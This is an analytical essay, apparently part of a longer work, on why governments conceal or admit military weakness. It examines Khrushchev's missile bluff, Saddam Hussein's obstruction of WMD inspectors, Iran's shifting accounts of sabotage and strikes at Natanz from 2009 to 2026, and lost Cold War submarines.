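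Avoiding escalation is the least obvious motive because the rival may help keep the secret. The Soviet Union hid its pilots' combat against American airmen in the Korean War, and the United States detected it but also kept quiet. Their involvement stayed secret until the United States declassified intelligence documents half a century later, according to a review in Lawfare. The political scientist Austin Carson studied the case in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and then wrote a book about such collusion, *Secret Wars*. In an interview with E-International Relations, titled *Austin Carson*, he attributes the collusion to fear of unwanted escalation, since wars are hard to keep limited.

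Shulsky (2019), reviewing the book *Secret Wars*, describes two ways secrecy helps. It keeps hawkish citizens on both sides from demanding victory, which leaves their leaders room to settle. It also lets each government show that it wants limits, for instance by not exposing the other when it could.

Carson writes about military interventions, but sabotage can create the same problem. If citizens learn that a rival has wrecked an important factory, they may demand retaliation that their government does not want. The government then has a reason to hide the damage even though the saboteur knows about the attack. If this was the motive, a historian should find evidence that the victim's leaders worried about public anger and that the saboteur also kept quiet.

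### Khrushchev's missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that could reach "any part of the globe". According to an unsigned article on the history site Weapons and Warfare, Moscow claimed in November 1958 to have begun serial production. Neither claim included the number of missiles, so American analysts had to estimate it. One national estimate projected 35 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. In another *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts considered three possible Soviet programmes and warned that either of the larger two could threaten America's bomber bases by the start of 1961.

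The estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The lower figure allowed that the Soviet Union might be able to fire only a token salvo, from its test range and perhaps one other site. American Air Force intelligence dissented, putting the number at about 50. Historians now generally think there were about half a dozen launchers in 1961. For mid-1963, Air Force intelligence predicted 250 launchers and the majority predicted 75 to 125. A later estimate that the State Department has published gave 105 to 120 operational launchers in October 1963, plus about 15 at the test range.

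The estimate changed partly because of evidence from Corona, an American photographic satellite that flew several successful missions from the summer of 1961. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, also supplied material on trouble in the missile programme, submarines stuck in port and gaps in early warning. But according to Weapons and Warfare, his material clashed so badly with what analysts expected that it did not change the estimates immediately.

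In June, CIA (1961) analysts had said they were so uncertain because American experience was a limited guide. Large missiles were new to both countries, and the Soviet Union might not operate them as the United States did. By September, analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. They listed five confirmed or possible launch complexes, two of them in places they had never suspected. They also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States.

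Military secrecy explains why the Soviet Union hid its launch sites in woods, but not why it boasted about its missiles. A bargaining motive explains the boasts better, especially the second, when Moscow announced serial production in the same month that Khrushchev demanded that American, British and French troops leave West Berlin. The first boast, in August 1957, fits less well because it followed the missile's first successful test and came with no such demand.

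The American estimates cannot show what Khrushchev wanted. They describe Soviet propaganda as cultivating "an image of great ICBM strength", but they record Washington's beliefs and don't include what he said in private. Besides Washington, he had generals, party colleagues and foreign allies to impress.

Fearon would expect a rival to discount such boasts, but Khrushchev's were more believable than most because the rocket was real. In October 1957 a version of it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch proved that the Soviet Union could build a very powerful rocket, but not how many it had. According to Weapons and Warfare, Americans also made the bluff more effective by habitually overestimating Soviet power, partly out of real fear but more often because of political and institutional interests.

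The weakness was also temporary, as in Powell's commitment problem. The first Soviet ICBM was reliable but probably too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. American analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better missile, which they expected to be ready in late 1962. Soviet exaggeration helped to hide the shortage in the meantime. If the United States had known about it earlier, it could have pressed its advantage for several years.

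Other gains from the bluff are harder to name. It still had some effect in the summer of 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis, when the official American estimate of Soviet missiles was still too high, but Western troops stayed in Berlin. The boasts also strengthened the case in Washington for building more American missiles, which left the Soviet Union further behind. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that the United States was stronger, without explaining how he knew.

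Khrushchev then tried to get real missiles within range of the United States. Weapons and Warfare describes a plan to ship medium- and intermediate-range missiles secretly to Cuba in 1962, with 40 launchers, more than the whole Soviet ICBM force in the September 1961 estimate. Khrushchev had other reasons for the plan, including the defence of Cuba, but the exposure of Soviet weakness made a quick remedy more attractive.

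### Did Saddam want Iran to wonder?

Iraq is a stranger case because its government denied having forbidden weapons, and by the end the denial was true. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, or WMD) and its longer-range missiles. Sanctions would remain until inspectors were satisfied. That year Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it had not declared, along with records that could have proved the destruction. The inspectors left in December 1998 and returned in late 2002. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no WMD programme. If Saddam Hussein had nothing to hide, why had he obstructed the inspectors for so long?

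The best-known answer is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team under Charles Duelfer, searched the country and questioned captured officials. In 2004 it found that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran, as RFE/RL reported. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the group's report, gives a possible reason. Saddam believed chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the war of 1980 to 1988. Without such weapons, his border forces could probably have held off the first two waves of an Iranian invasion, but would then have been overrun.

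The same chapter contains evidence against this answer. No Iraqi decision-maker described Iran as an imminent threat between 1991 and 2003. From 1998 Iraqi leaders saw it as a long-term danger, partly because they thought Iranian troops were poorly prepared. Duelfer's team also warned that many of the detainees feared prosecution and blamed people who were dead or out of reach.

Saddam seemed to confirm the theory. In 2004, FBI agents led by George Piro, an Arabic speaker, held 20 formal interviews and at least five casual conversations with him (Battle 2009, *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*). In one of the conversations, on 11 June, he said that Iraq could not appear weak to its enemies, especially Iran. He said he had kept the inspectors out because they would have shown the Iranians where to do the most damage. He pointed to his arm and said that a blow to the elbow or wrist would disable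 it, while a blow to the forearm would not. According to the FBI's notes (FBI 2004), he worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American retaliation.

The FBI went further in a summary published in 2008, stating that Saddam had misled the world into believing he had WMD because he feared an Iranian invasion. The notes of 11 June support a narrower claim about military secrecy. The arm comparison is about Iraq's weak points, which inspectors could have exposed whether or not Iran believed in hidden weapons, so it does not describe a bluff.

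Saddam came closest to admitting a bluff when he discussed a speech of June 2000, in which he had said that Iraq would not disarm until the whole region did. He told Piro that the speech was partly a response to threats from Iraq's neighbours. But he also said it was meant to show that Iraq had complied with the UN by destroying its weapons.

The interviews are weak evidence in any case. In the first session, an agent asked Saddam about his mistakes, and he replied, "Do you think I would tell my enemy if I made a mistake?" The FBI notes and the Duelfer report are also not independent of each other, because Duelfer's team used remarks from Saddam's debriefer, who knew what the team wanted to find out.

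### What the Iraqi records contain

Saddam recorded many of his meetings, and after the invasion American forces and Iraqi dissidents seized those recordings along with millions of pages of files. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) reports that scholars have found no strategy of "deterrence by doubt" in them. The phrase came from an Iraqi general in a post-war interview, but he later said that Western news reports had influenced him and that Saddam had never hinted at having the weapons.

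At a closed meeting in 1998, Saddam told senior colleagues that they might think Iraq still had hidden weapons. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he said. This shows that he knew the truth, but he could still have been bluffing abroad. The rest of their discussions are better evidence of his motive. In the meetings quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study based on the captured records, Saddam and his advisers talk at length about how to end the sanctions and hardly at all about keeping Iran guessing.

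Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, attributes the concealment to Iraq's earlier lies. Revealing more about its old programmes would make the regime look like a cheat and probably keep the sanctions in place, but continuing to deny them would keep the sanctions in place too. Saddam also struggled to control his officials, some of whom feared that a new disclosure would anger him even when he had authorised it. In August 1995 he ordered full cooperation, but officials still behaved as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's announcement of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*.

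The FBI notes offer some support for this. Saddam said on 13 May 2004 that loyal officials had found it hard to be told one day to open all their files to outsiders. He also said he had asked his ministers several times whether Iraq had any WMD he did not know about.

The timing of Iraq's admissions is the strongest evidence. In the spring of 1991 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, told the scientist preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration to write only about activities "that are known already". Iraq later admitted to its plans for a uranium enrichment plant and to a weapons research site after inspectors produced evidence of each. When the regime thought a secret was safe, it worked hard to keep it. At one centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica that had no traces of enriched uranium.

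On 7 August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. His defection was close to a natural experiment, because the UN was about to learn far more while the threat from Iran had not changed. Within a week an Iraqi official had listed the programmes Kamil knew about and noted which ones Iraq had declared. Other officials packed documents into a henhouse on a farm Kamil owned, and on 18 August one of them hinted to inspectors that they should look there. The CIA later concluded that major concealment ended that year.

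Becoming more open at that moment made sense if Saddam was hiding only what the inspectors did not yet know, but much less sense if he mainly wanted to keep Iran in doubt. The new candour did not help him, because it revealed that Iraq had gone further in arming missiles and bombs with biological agents than the inspectors had suspected, and they trusted Iraq's statements even less afterwards.

The records therefore fit fear and confusion much better than a bluff against Iran. But the fear was partly about bargaining. Iraq hoped to get better terms by hiding its past programmes from the governments that controlled the sanctions. It announced its current weakness, the lack of weapons, many times, but it had destroyed the proof and few people believed it.

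Old suspicions also affected how Americans read new evidence. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN about intercepted orders to clean a site before inspectors arrived. According to Helfont, the Iraqis worried that inspectors would find residue from a long-defunct programme and mistake it for a current one.

### What remains in dispute

Fear of a coup may explain some of the obstruction. Helfont describes an article by Gregory Koblentz about the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam from plots and had also run the early effort to deceive inspectors. To account for that effort, Iraq would have had to open the agency to inspection teams that American intelligence had penetrated, and the United States had already attempted one coup. This motive is fear for survival at home, but the danger comes from a foreign enemy, so it doesn't fit in a single row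 of the table.

Scholars also disagree about how much of the failure was Iraq's own doing. *Sanctions with Inspectors* builds on Braut-Hegghammer's work but argues that it puts too much weight on Iraqi mismanagement. Saddam's advisers doubted that the United States would ever lift the sanctions, and a state that expects punishment whatever it says gains little by confessing. American officials gave the advisers good reason for doubt. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that the sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

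Others still defend the idea that Saddam was deliberately ambiguous. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva grants that it is hard to prove a negative, but argues that he never really tried. It says he was addressing several audiences, including Iran and Iraq's Shia majority, which he feared might rebel. But Hans Blix, who led the inspectors in 2002 and 2003, remembered an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence for them. By then, an American invasion was a more urgent threat than Iran, so Saddam might have given up the ambiguity even if he had once valued it.

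The lack of any mention of a bluff in the surviving records is stronger evidence against one if Saddam was likely to have mentioned it. Suppose a historian starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that he was bluffing. If a bluffing strategy had a 70 per cent chance of leaving a trace in the records, finding none lowers the estimate to about 23 per cent. If the chance of a trace was only 20 per cent, the estimate falls only to about 44 per cent. Duelfer's team described Saddam as a man who pondered big decisions for months and shared his thoughts with few advisers, which suggests the lower figure. But he talked freely on tape about using biological weapons against Saudi and Israeli cities, so he was not always careful about what he recorded.

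The years from 1998 to 2002, when Iraq kept inspectors out, are the hardest to explain. Saddam had given up hope of ending the sanctions through cooperation, he feared a coup, and he later said he did not want Iran to see his weak points. Each motive would have been reason enough to refuse, so we cannot tell from the refusal alone which mattered most.

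## How Iran described the damage at Natanz

Iran let UN inspectors into Natanz, its main site for enriching uranium, whereas Iraq shut them out for years. The inspectors could count the centrifuges at Natanz. Attackers have damaged the site at least four times since 2009, and Iranian officials eventually commented each time. Their statements can therefore be checked against the inspectors' measurements, which is rarely possible when a country hides a weakness.

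Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need less than 5 per cent, and weapons usually need about 90. Natanz enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, linked in groups called cascades that originally held 164 machines each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, sent inspectors to the underground plant, kept cameras there and reported to its member states every few months.

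### About a thousand broken machines

The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel built, attacked the devices that control the speed of the centrifuges' motors. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a report from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, describes the sequence. The worm first raised the speed from the normal 1,064 hertz towards 1,410 for 15 minutes. The rotors could survive little more than 1,400. About 27 days later it slowed the motors for 50 minutes, then waited and repeated the sequence. It also switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

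The operators saw old sensor readings that looked normal. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), the managers blamed human error. Iran probably did not know at first that it had been attacked, in which case its early silence about the worm can't have been a bluff.

On 2 November 2009, Iran was feeding uranium gas into all 18 cascades of one unit and six cascades of a second, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) records that by the end of January 2010, workers had disconnected machines in 11 of the second unit's other cascades. Those 11 cascades had room for 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines in all. Warrick's *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (2011) reports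 that cameras at the plant filmed workers hauling away crates of broken equipment and then bringing in hundreds of new centrifuges.

The number of these losses that Stuxnet caused is harder to establish. Officials close to the IAEA told the institute that up to 10 per cent of Iran's centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year. With about 8,700 installed, some 430 might have broken in six months without sabotage. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the speed controllers that Stuxnet targeted, and they considered faulty manufacturing as another explanation. Barzashka (2013) goes further in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calling the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive.

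The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months of heaviest losses. Albright and colleagues point out that output was still far below what the machines were designed to produce, so the worm may have kept it from rising faster. But a negotiator who cared mainly about Iran's output would have seen no sudden weakness to exploit.

### From denial to a limited admission

Iran began answering questions about Stuxnet in September 2010. Arrott (2010) reported in *Iran* that the head of the Bushehr nuclear power plant said the worm had infected some employees' software but not affected the plant. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called reports of damage part of a "soft war" against Iran, according to Kyiv Post's *Atomic chief*. These denials concerned Bushehr, where workers were about to load the first fuel, and may have been meant to reassure people who feared an accident.

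On 22 November, diplomats told the Associated Press that technical problems had forced Iran to temporarily shut down thousands of centrifuges at Natanz. The head of Iran's nuclear programme, Ali Akbar Salehi, replied the next day that young Iranian scientists had stopped the virus before it did any harm, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

That same day, the IAEA reported that its inspectors had found Iran feeding no cascades on 16 November. Iran told the agency that 28 were running again by 22 November. The report, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010), gives no cause for the halt. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) speculates that Stuxnet was responsible.

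On 29 November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told reporters that Iran's enemies had used software to cause problems "for a limited number of our centrifuges". The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says nuclear sites affected by Stuxnet virus* reported that this was the first time Iran had said so. He added that Iranian experts had found the source and that the attackers could no longer do it again. When a reporter asked whether the software was Stuxnet, he answered "silence", according to the news report *Ahmadinejad* (2010).

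A thousand machines would be about 11.5 per cent of the peak number installed, so "limited" was vague but not clearly false. However, it contradicted Salehi's statement six days earlier that nothing was harmed.

Ahmadinejad spoke a week before negotiators from Iran and six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) met in Geneva. The IAEA had just told its members about the halt, so admitting the losses revealed little, and Ahmadinejad could use the admission to say that the trouble was over. Otherwise, a government that was hiding its losses to get better terms would be unlikely to admit them just before negotiations.

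Little in the talks suggests that either side thought Iran had become weak. The Geneva meeting ended on 7 December with no progress on the demand that Iran curb its nuclear work, according to DW's *Slow progress* (2010). The next round, in Istanbul in January, failed after Iran set preconditions on enrichment and sanctions, according to The Iran Primer's *Why the Istanbul talks failed*. Successful concealment could explain Iran's firmness, but so could a quick recovery, since by then Iran had more centrifuges enriching uranium than in February 2010.

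News of the setback may even have helped Iran. Between the two rounds, American officials concluded that sanctions, sabotage and Iran's own technical troubles had slowed the programme. *Buying Time with Iran* (Ignatius, 2011) reports that one of them saw "a little bit of space" before any military showdown, and treats Ahmadinejad's statement as the most direct confirmation that sabotage had worked. An admission of weakness can calm a rival that fears what a state is about to become. Datamation quotes Barzashka's view that Iran increased its weapons potential "while the world thought its nuclear programme had been set back". No evidence shows that Ahmadinejad intended this effect.

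In September 2012, Fereydoon Abbasi, then head of Iran's nuclear programme, told the newspaper *Al-Hayat* that Iran had given foreign intelligence false information. "Sometimes we present a weakness that we do not in fact really have", he said, and sometimes Iran pretended to be strong, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Iran gives spies false info*. The first is the feigned weakness that Slantchev modelled, but Abbasi's word is poor evidence for it, because an official whose programme has suffered well-known failures has good reason to say that some of them were tricks.

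### An explosion with no talks to protect

At about 2 a.m. on 2 July 2020, an explosion wrecked an above-ground building at Natanz. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said there were no casualties and enrichment was continuing (EA WorldView, 2020). Both statements seem to have been true. According to the Arms Control Association, the blast did not affect the enrichment area.

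Kamalvandi at first left out the building's purpose. On 5 July he said that it was used to assemble advanced centrifuges and that much of its precision equipment was damaged or destroyed. *Iran Admits Serious Damage to Natanz Nuclear Site, Setting Back Program* (Fassihi, Pérez-Peña and Bergman, 2020) reported that Iranian officials acknowledged a delay of months. The Intercept (2021) later reported that about three-quarters of the assembly plant was destroyed.

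The United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran two years earlier, and the two governments were not negotiating a return to it. Iran therefore had little immediate reason to protect its bargaining position, although it might have expected talks after the American election that November. It also had little chance of hiding the damage, because satellites could photograph it. Iran's Atomic Energy Organization released a picture of the building.

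Officials were more careful about the cause, saying that they knew it but would not discuss it for security reasons, according to Iran International. Dawn (2021) reported that they later called the explosion sabotage and began rebuilding the plant deep inside a nearby mountain. If the saboteur had an agent or a supplier inside the site, revealing the investigators' findings could have helped that person escape, whereas describing the ruined equipment carried no such risk.

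### A blackout during the Vienna talks

In early April 2021, diplomats met in Vienna to discuss how Iran and the United States could both return to the 2015 deal. American and European officials called the first round constructive. On 11 April, Natanz lost power. Centrifuges that lose power suddenly can spin out of control and break.

Iran's account changed within a day. Kamalvandi first told state television that there was "no casualty or damage" and that he did not yet know the cause, according to UNB's *blackout strikes Iran’s Natanz nuclear site*. Salehi called the event "nuclear terrorism" that day. On 12 April, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the attack had damaged IR-1 centrifuges, the oldest type, but gave no details, DW reported. Kamalvandi later confirmed an explosion but described the structural damage as minor, according to Janes.

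In the following weeks, officials said they were replacing damaged machines. Alireza Zakani, who headed the Iranian parliament's research centre, said several thousand had been damaged or destroyed. Iran Times (2021) found no other official who gave a number. Zakani was a hard-line critic of President Hassan Rouhani's government and ran for president that spring, so he had reason to make the failure look large. Rouhani's officials had domestic political reasons to play it down, regardless of what foreign governments might hear.

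Reuters reported at the end of May that IAEA inspectors had found 20 cascades enriching uranium in the underground plant. A senior diplomat said there had been 35 to 37 before the blackout. Some of the idle cascades might have been undamaged, but a drop of more than two-fifths is hard to reconcile with the claim of "no damage".

Iranian officials were vague about the damage to the centrifuges but loudly condemned the attack. The foreign minister, Javad Zarif, wrote to the UN secretary-general that attacking a nuclear site under international safeguards risked releasing radioactive material and was a war crime. He accused Israel of trying to prevent the revival of the nuclear deal. The Iran Primer published his letter, which mentions a "disruption of the operations" of the plant. Zarif could present Iran as a victim without saying how much the attack had weakened it.

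On 13 April, Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, and it started later that week. It had never gone above 20 per cent. Rouhani presented the step as a response to the attack. Most of the work of reaching weapons grade is already done at 60 per cent, so this gave Iran something new to bargain with in Vienna. Enriching to that level also needed only a small number of advanced centrifuges in a separate plant at Natanz, so Iran could show progress without repairing the main hall.

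Iran had taken a similar step in February 2010. Nine days after the IAEA recorded the disconnected cascades, Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent with a single cascade of 164 machines. Iran said it needed the uranium to fuel a research reactor in Tehran, and it might have done the same if nothing had broken. The 2021 case is stronger evidence because Iran's own president linked the new step to the attack. It is probably the best evidence that bargaining shaped Iran's response to damage at Natanz, though it shows Iran making up for a loss in public.

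### The strikes of 2025 and the end of inspections

Iran and the United States were negotiating again in June 2025, with another round of talks due in Oman on 15 June. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. That day, an Iranian spokesman said that most of the damage at Natanz was on the surface. The IAEA reported that Israel had destroyed the small plant there that enriched uranium to 60 per cent, and that the loss of electricity might have damaged the centrifuges underground. American bombers hit Natanz and the nuclear sites at Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June.

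Iranian leaders then disagreed in public. On 25 June, a Foreign Ministry spokesman told Al Jazeera that the nuclear sites were "badly damaged". The next day the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that the American strikes had achieved nothing significant. In July the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Fox News that the damage was severe and that experts were still trying to find out what had happened to the enriched uranium.

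Each man described the damage in a way that suited his job. Khamenei was claiming that Iran had won. Araghchi wanted the United States to compensate Iran before new talks, and greater damage would support a larger claim. He may also have hoped to persuade foreign governments that nothing worth bombing remained. Araghchi's remark about the uranium suggests that the government did not fully know its own losses, which makes it harder to read any of these statements as a deliberate bluff.

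Inspectors could no longer settle the matter. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and the agency has had no access to the key sites since the June 2025 war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more attacks on nuclear facilities. In a confidential report in June 2026, the IAEA said it had no information on the stockpile of enriched uranium, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). The stockpile had included about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing started in 2025.

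An interim agreement to end the second war seemed to offer inspectors a chance to return. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said on 24 June that they would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could come only after a final deal, as News Channel 5's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported. Iran's deputy foreign minister added that the United States would first have to end all sanctions, according to Xinhua's *国际原子能机构：尚未获准进入伊朗核设施* (2026). In an interview on 3 July, Grossi said satellite images showed severe damage and blocked roads. His "general impression" was that the uranium was still in the facilities.

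In September, Grossi said that inspectors had had almost no access to any of Iran's nuclear facilities for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026). The agency has never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the 2025 war, and by November it had not confirmed the plant's location, as i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026) reported. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany again demanded access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

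Refusing to admit inspectors can help Iran bargain. The uranium is a valuable asset if it is intact, but much less valuable if it lies under rubble that nobody can clear. While inspectors stay out, Iran's rivals can't be sure which is true, so Iran can demand the same concessions either way. Its offer to discuss inspections in return for an end to sanctions fits this account well.

The secrecy also fits a fear of being bombed again. Inspectors who found the surviving uranium would reveal its location to Israel and the United States, much as Saddam Hussein said inspectors would have shown Iran where to strike. Iran's insistence on waiting for a final peace deal fits both motives, because a deal would lift sanctions and also reduce the danger of another attack. The secrecy did not prevent the second war.

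### What Iran could gain by playing down the damage

Iran's first accounts did not last long in any of the four cases.

| Damage | First account | Admission | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | 23 November 2010: the worm did no harm | 29 November 2010: problems with a "limited number" of centrifuges | The number of machines installed and running |
| Explosion, July 2020 | 2 July: no casualties, enrichment continues | 5 July: significant damage and delay | A ruined building above ground |
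| Blackout, April 2021 | 11 April: no damage | 12 April: damage to IR-1 centrifuges | Cascades running when inspectors visited |
| Strikes, June 2025 | 13 June: mostly surface damage | 25 June: bad damage | Satellite images |

A denial that lasts between one and twelve days is of little use in a negotiation that lasts for months. Some officials may have given their first accounts before they knew what had happened. Kamalvandi said in 2021 that he did not know what had caused the blackout, and damage to thousands of machines underground takes time to assess. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for Salehi's denial, because he spoke most of a year after workers had removed the broken centrifuges.

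The foreign governments in the 2010 talks had access to the IAEA's figures before Ahmadinejad admitted anything. Many Iranians probably did not follow those reports, and they were the ones who might blame the government for a costly failure. By the tests for motive used on Iraq, hiding more from the public than from the rival suggests that a government wants to avoid embarrassment at home.

But Iran never told the IAEA which speed controllers it used at Natanz or let inspectors look closely at the control equipment, according to Albright and colleagues. The worm had attacked this equipment, and an attacker who knew how Iran had changed it could have written a better worm. Iran was open about the broken machines, or at least resigned to inspectors seeing them, but it kept secret the information that could help someone break more. This looks like ordinary military secrecy.

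Iran also knew more than the inspectors about how fast it could recover. It could not legally buy nuclear equipment abroad, and outsiders could only guess how many spare centrifuges and parts it had. Iran could have improved its bargaining terms by playing down how long recovery would take, because the length of a setback can matter more than the number of machines damaged.

Suppose, based roughly on the 2021 figures, that the plant had 36 cascades and the blackout stopped 16 of them until repairs were complete. If repairs took three months, Iran would lose 48 cascade-months of work, or 11 per cent of a year's output. If they took nine months, it would lose 33 per cent. In either case, inspectors would count 20 working cascades on their first visit. A rival that expected the longer delay might wait for better terms, so Iran had reason to claim that its experts had the problem under control.

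Inspections also limited how long an optimistic claim could help Iran. The next IAEA report, about three months later, would show how many cascades were running again, so the claim could influence one or two rounds of talks before it was tested. When Iran's output recovered, as it did after Stuxnet, the reports gave its rivals proof of the recovery from a source they trusted, which Iran's own claims could not do.

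Iran sometimes volunteered bad news that inspectors had not reported. At an IAEA meeting in September 2012, Abbasi announced that explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant on 17 August, and that the same had happened at Natanz. He also suggested that saboteurs had infiltrated the agency. He spoke shortly before Iran was due to meet the world powers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian official suggests ‘saboteurs’ in U.N. nuclear agency* (2012). Admitting that power lines had been cut revealed little about Iran's strength, and the story gave Abbasi an argument against letting inspectors see more.

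### What the attackers said

An attacker also has to decide whether to talk about the damage. The Star-Advertiser's *Iran’s nuclear setbacks* notes that the United States and its allies avoided publicly discussing the suspected sabotage campaign around the time of Stuxnet. A worm is effective only while the victim does not know how it works, and a public boast could have pushed Iran to retaliate. Iran also seldom raised the subject and gave few details when it did. This resembles the tacit collusion over Soviet pilots in Korea. However, Ahmadinejad broke the silence fairly soon, and nothing shows that either government was trying to help the other.

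By 2020, anonymous officials were talking within days of an attack. A Middle Eastern security official said that Israeli operatives had planted the July bomb to "send a signal" and had completely destroyed the building, according to Warrick in *Signs Increasingly Point to Sabotage in Explosion at Iranian Nuclear Complex*. Such a signal works only if the target and its backers hear about the damage. In 2021, unnamed Israeli and American intelligence officials said that Iran could need at least nine months to restore production, according to Fassihi, Gladstone and Bergman (2021) in *Blackout Hits Iran Nuclear Site in What Appears to Be Israeli Sabotage*. The officials spoke on the day of the blackout, probably before even Iran knew how many machines it had lost.

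Attackers can mislead people about the method as well as the result. The BBC's *Iran nuclear attack* suggests a country such as Israel might sometimes prefer people to believe that a physical attack was a cyberattack. A false story about a computer fault could lead investigators to look in the wrong place.

The two sides' accounts differed most in 2025. President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Trump and Khamenei both had consequential decisions to defend, and Khamenei played down the same damage that Trump played up.

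Iran and its enemies came closest to agreeing about the damage in July 2020. Iranian officials admitted that it would delay their advanced centrifuges by months, and foreign officials described a building in ruins. Because Iran had reason to understate the delay and its enemies had reason to exaggerate it, the estimate of months is more believable than almost anything either side said about Natanz in other years.

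## What was said and hidden about lost Cold War submarines

Nobody outside a navy keeps count of its submarines on patrol, whereas UN inspectors could count the centrifuges at Natanz. Submarines on patrol stay hidden and seldom use their radios, so a navy may take days to realise that one has sunk. Its rival may find out early, late or never. The United States and the Soviet Union handled such losses very differently.

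| Submarine | When its owner announced the loss | What the owner withheld | What the rival already knew | Relations at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresher (US), April 1963 | Within about a day | Most of the inquiry's testimony | No known Soviet detection | Calmer after the Cuban missile crisis |
| K-129 (USSR), March 1968 | Never publicly in the Cold War; privately in March 1975 | Everything | Where the wreck lay | Vietnam War, then détente by the time of the salvage |
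| Scorpion (US), May 1968 | 5 June 1968, about two weeks later | Its mission and the likeliest cause | No known Soviet detection | Vietnam War |
| K-219 (USSR), October 1986 | About a day after the fire, before it sank | The long-term risk of contamination | What aircraft overhead could photograph | A week before the Reykjavik summit |
| Komsomolets (USSR), April 1989 | Within about a day | The cause, and whether it carried nuclear weapons | That it had burned and probably sunk | Rapidly improving |

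### American losses with secret explanations

The Thresher, the first of a new class of attack submarine, sank during a deep dive 220 miles east of Cape Cod on 10 April 1963, killing 112 crew members and 17 shipyard personnel. The commander of the Atlantic Fleet ordered a court of inquiry the same day, according to the U.S. Navy, and reporters sat in on some of the testimony. The Navy could not have hidden the deaths from the families for long, so it had little choice about announcing the loss.

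It had more choice about whether to explain the loss. The court thought a burst seawater pipe had probably flooded the engine room. Defense Media Network reports that the court also found several weaknesses in the submarine's design. Sister submarines would use much the same design for decades, so a Soviet planner could have learned from the testimony how deep they dived and what was likely to fail.

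The acoustic evidence was sensitive too. Bruce Rule, a naval acoustics expert who testified at the inquiry, disputes that a pipe burst in The Day's *Retired submariner hopes to shine new light on sinking of the Thresher*, because the recordings contain no sound of high-pressure water hitting the hull. Publishing that argument in 1963 would have shown how much the Navy's listening equipment could pick up.

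The Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. In October the Navy announced that a research ship had found the wreck, and on 31 January 1969 it released a terse summary of its inquiry, according to HistoryNet. The Navy said in the summary that the available evidence could not establish a certain cause. In the full findings, secret until 1993, the court of inquiry called an explosion outside the hull the "most likely" cause, 19FortyFive reports. In the court's preferred scenario, which Burns describes in *Navy releases reports on sunken nuclear subs*, a torpedo's motor started by accident inside its tube, the crew ejected the torpedo, and it armed itself and turned back toward the Scorpion.

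The public summary was accurate, since the court was uncertain, but it left out a possible fault in a weapon that other American submarines carried. The Navy also kept the Scorpion's last mission secret. It had sent the submarine to shadow a Soviet flotilla doing acoustic work, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article.

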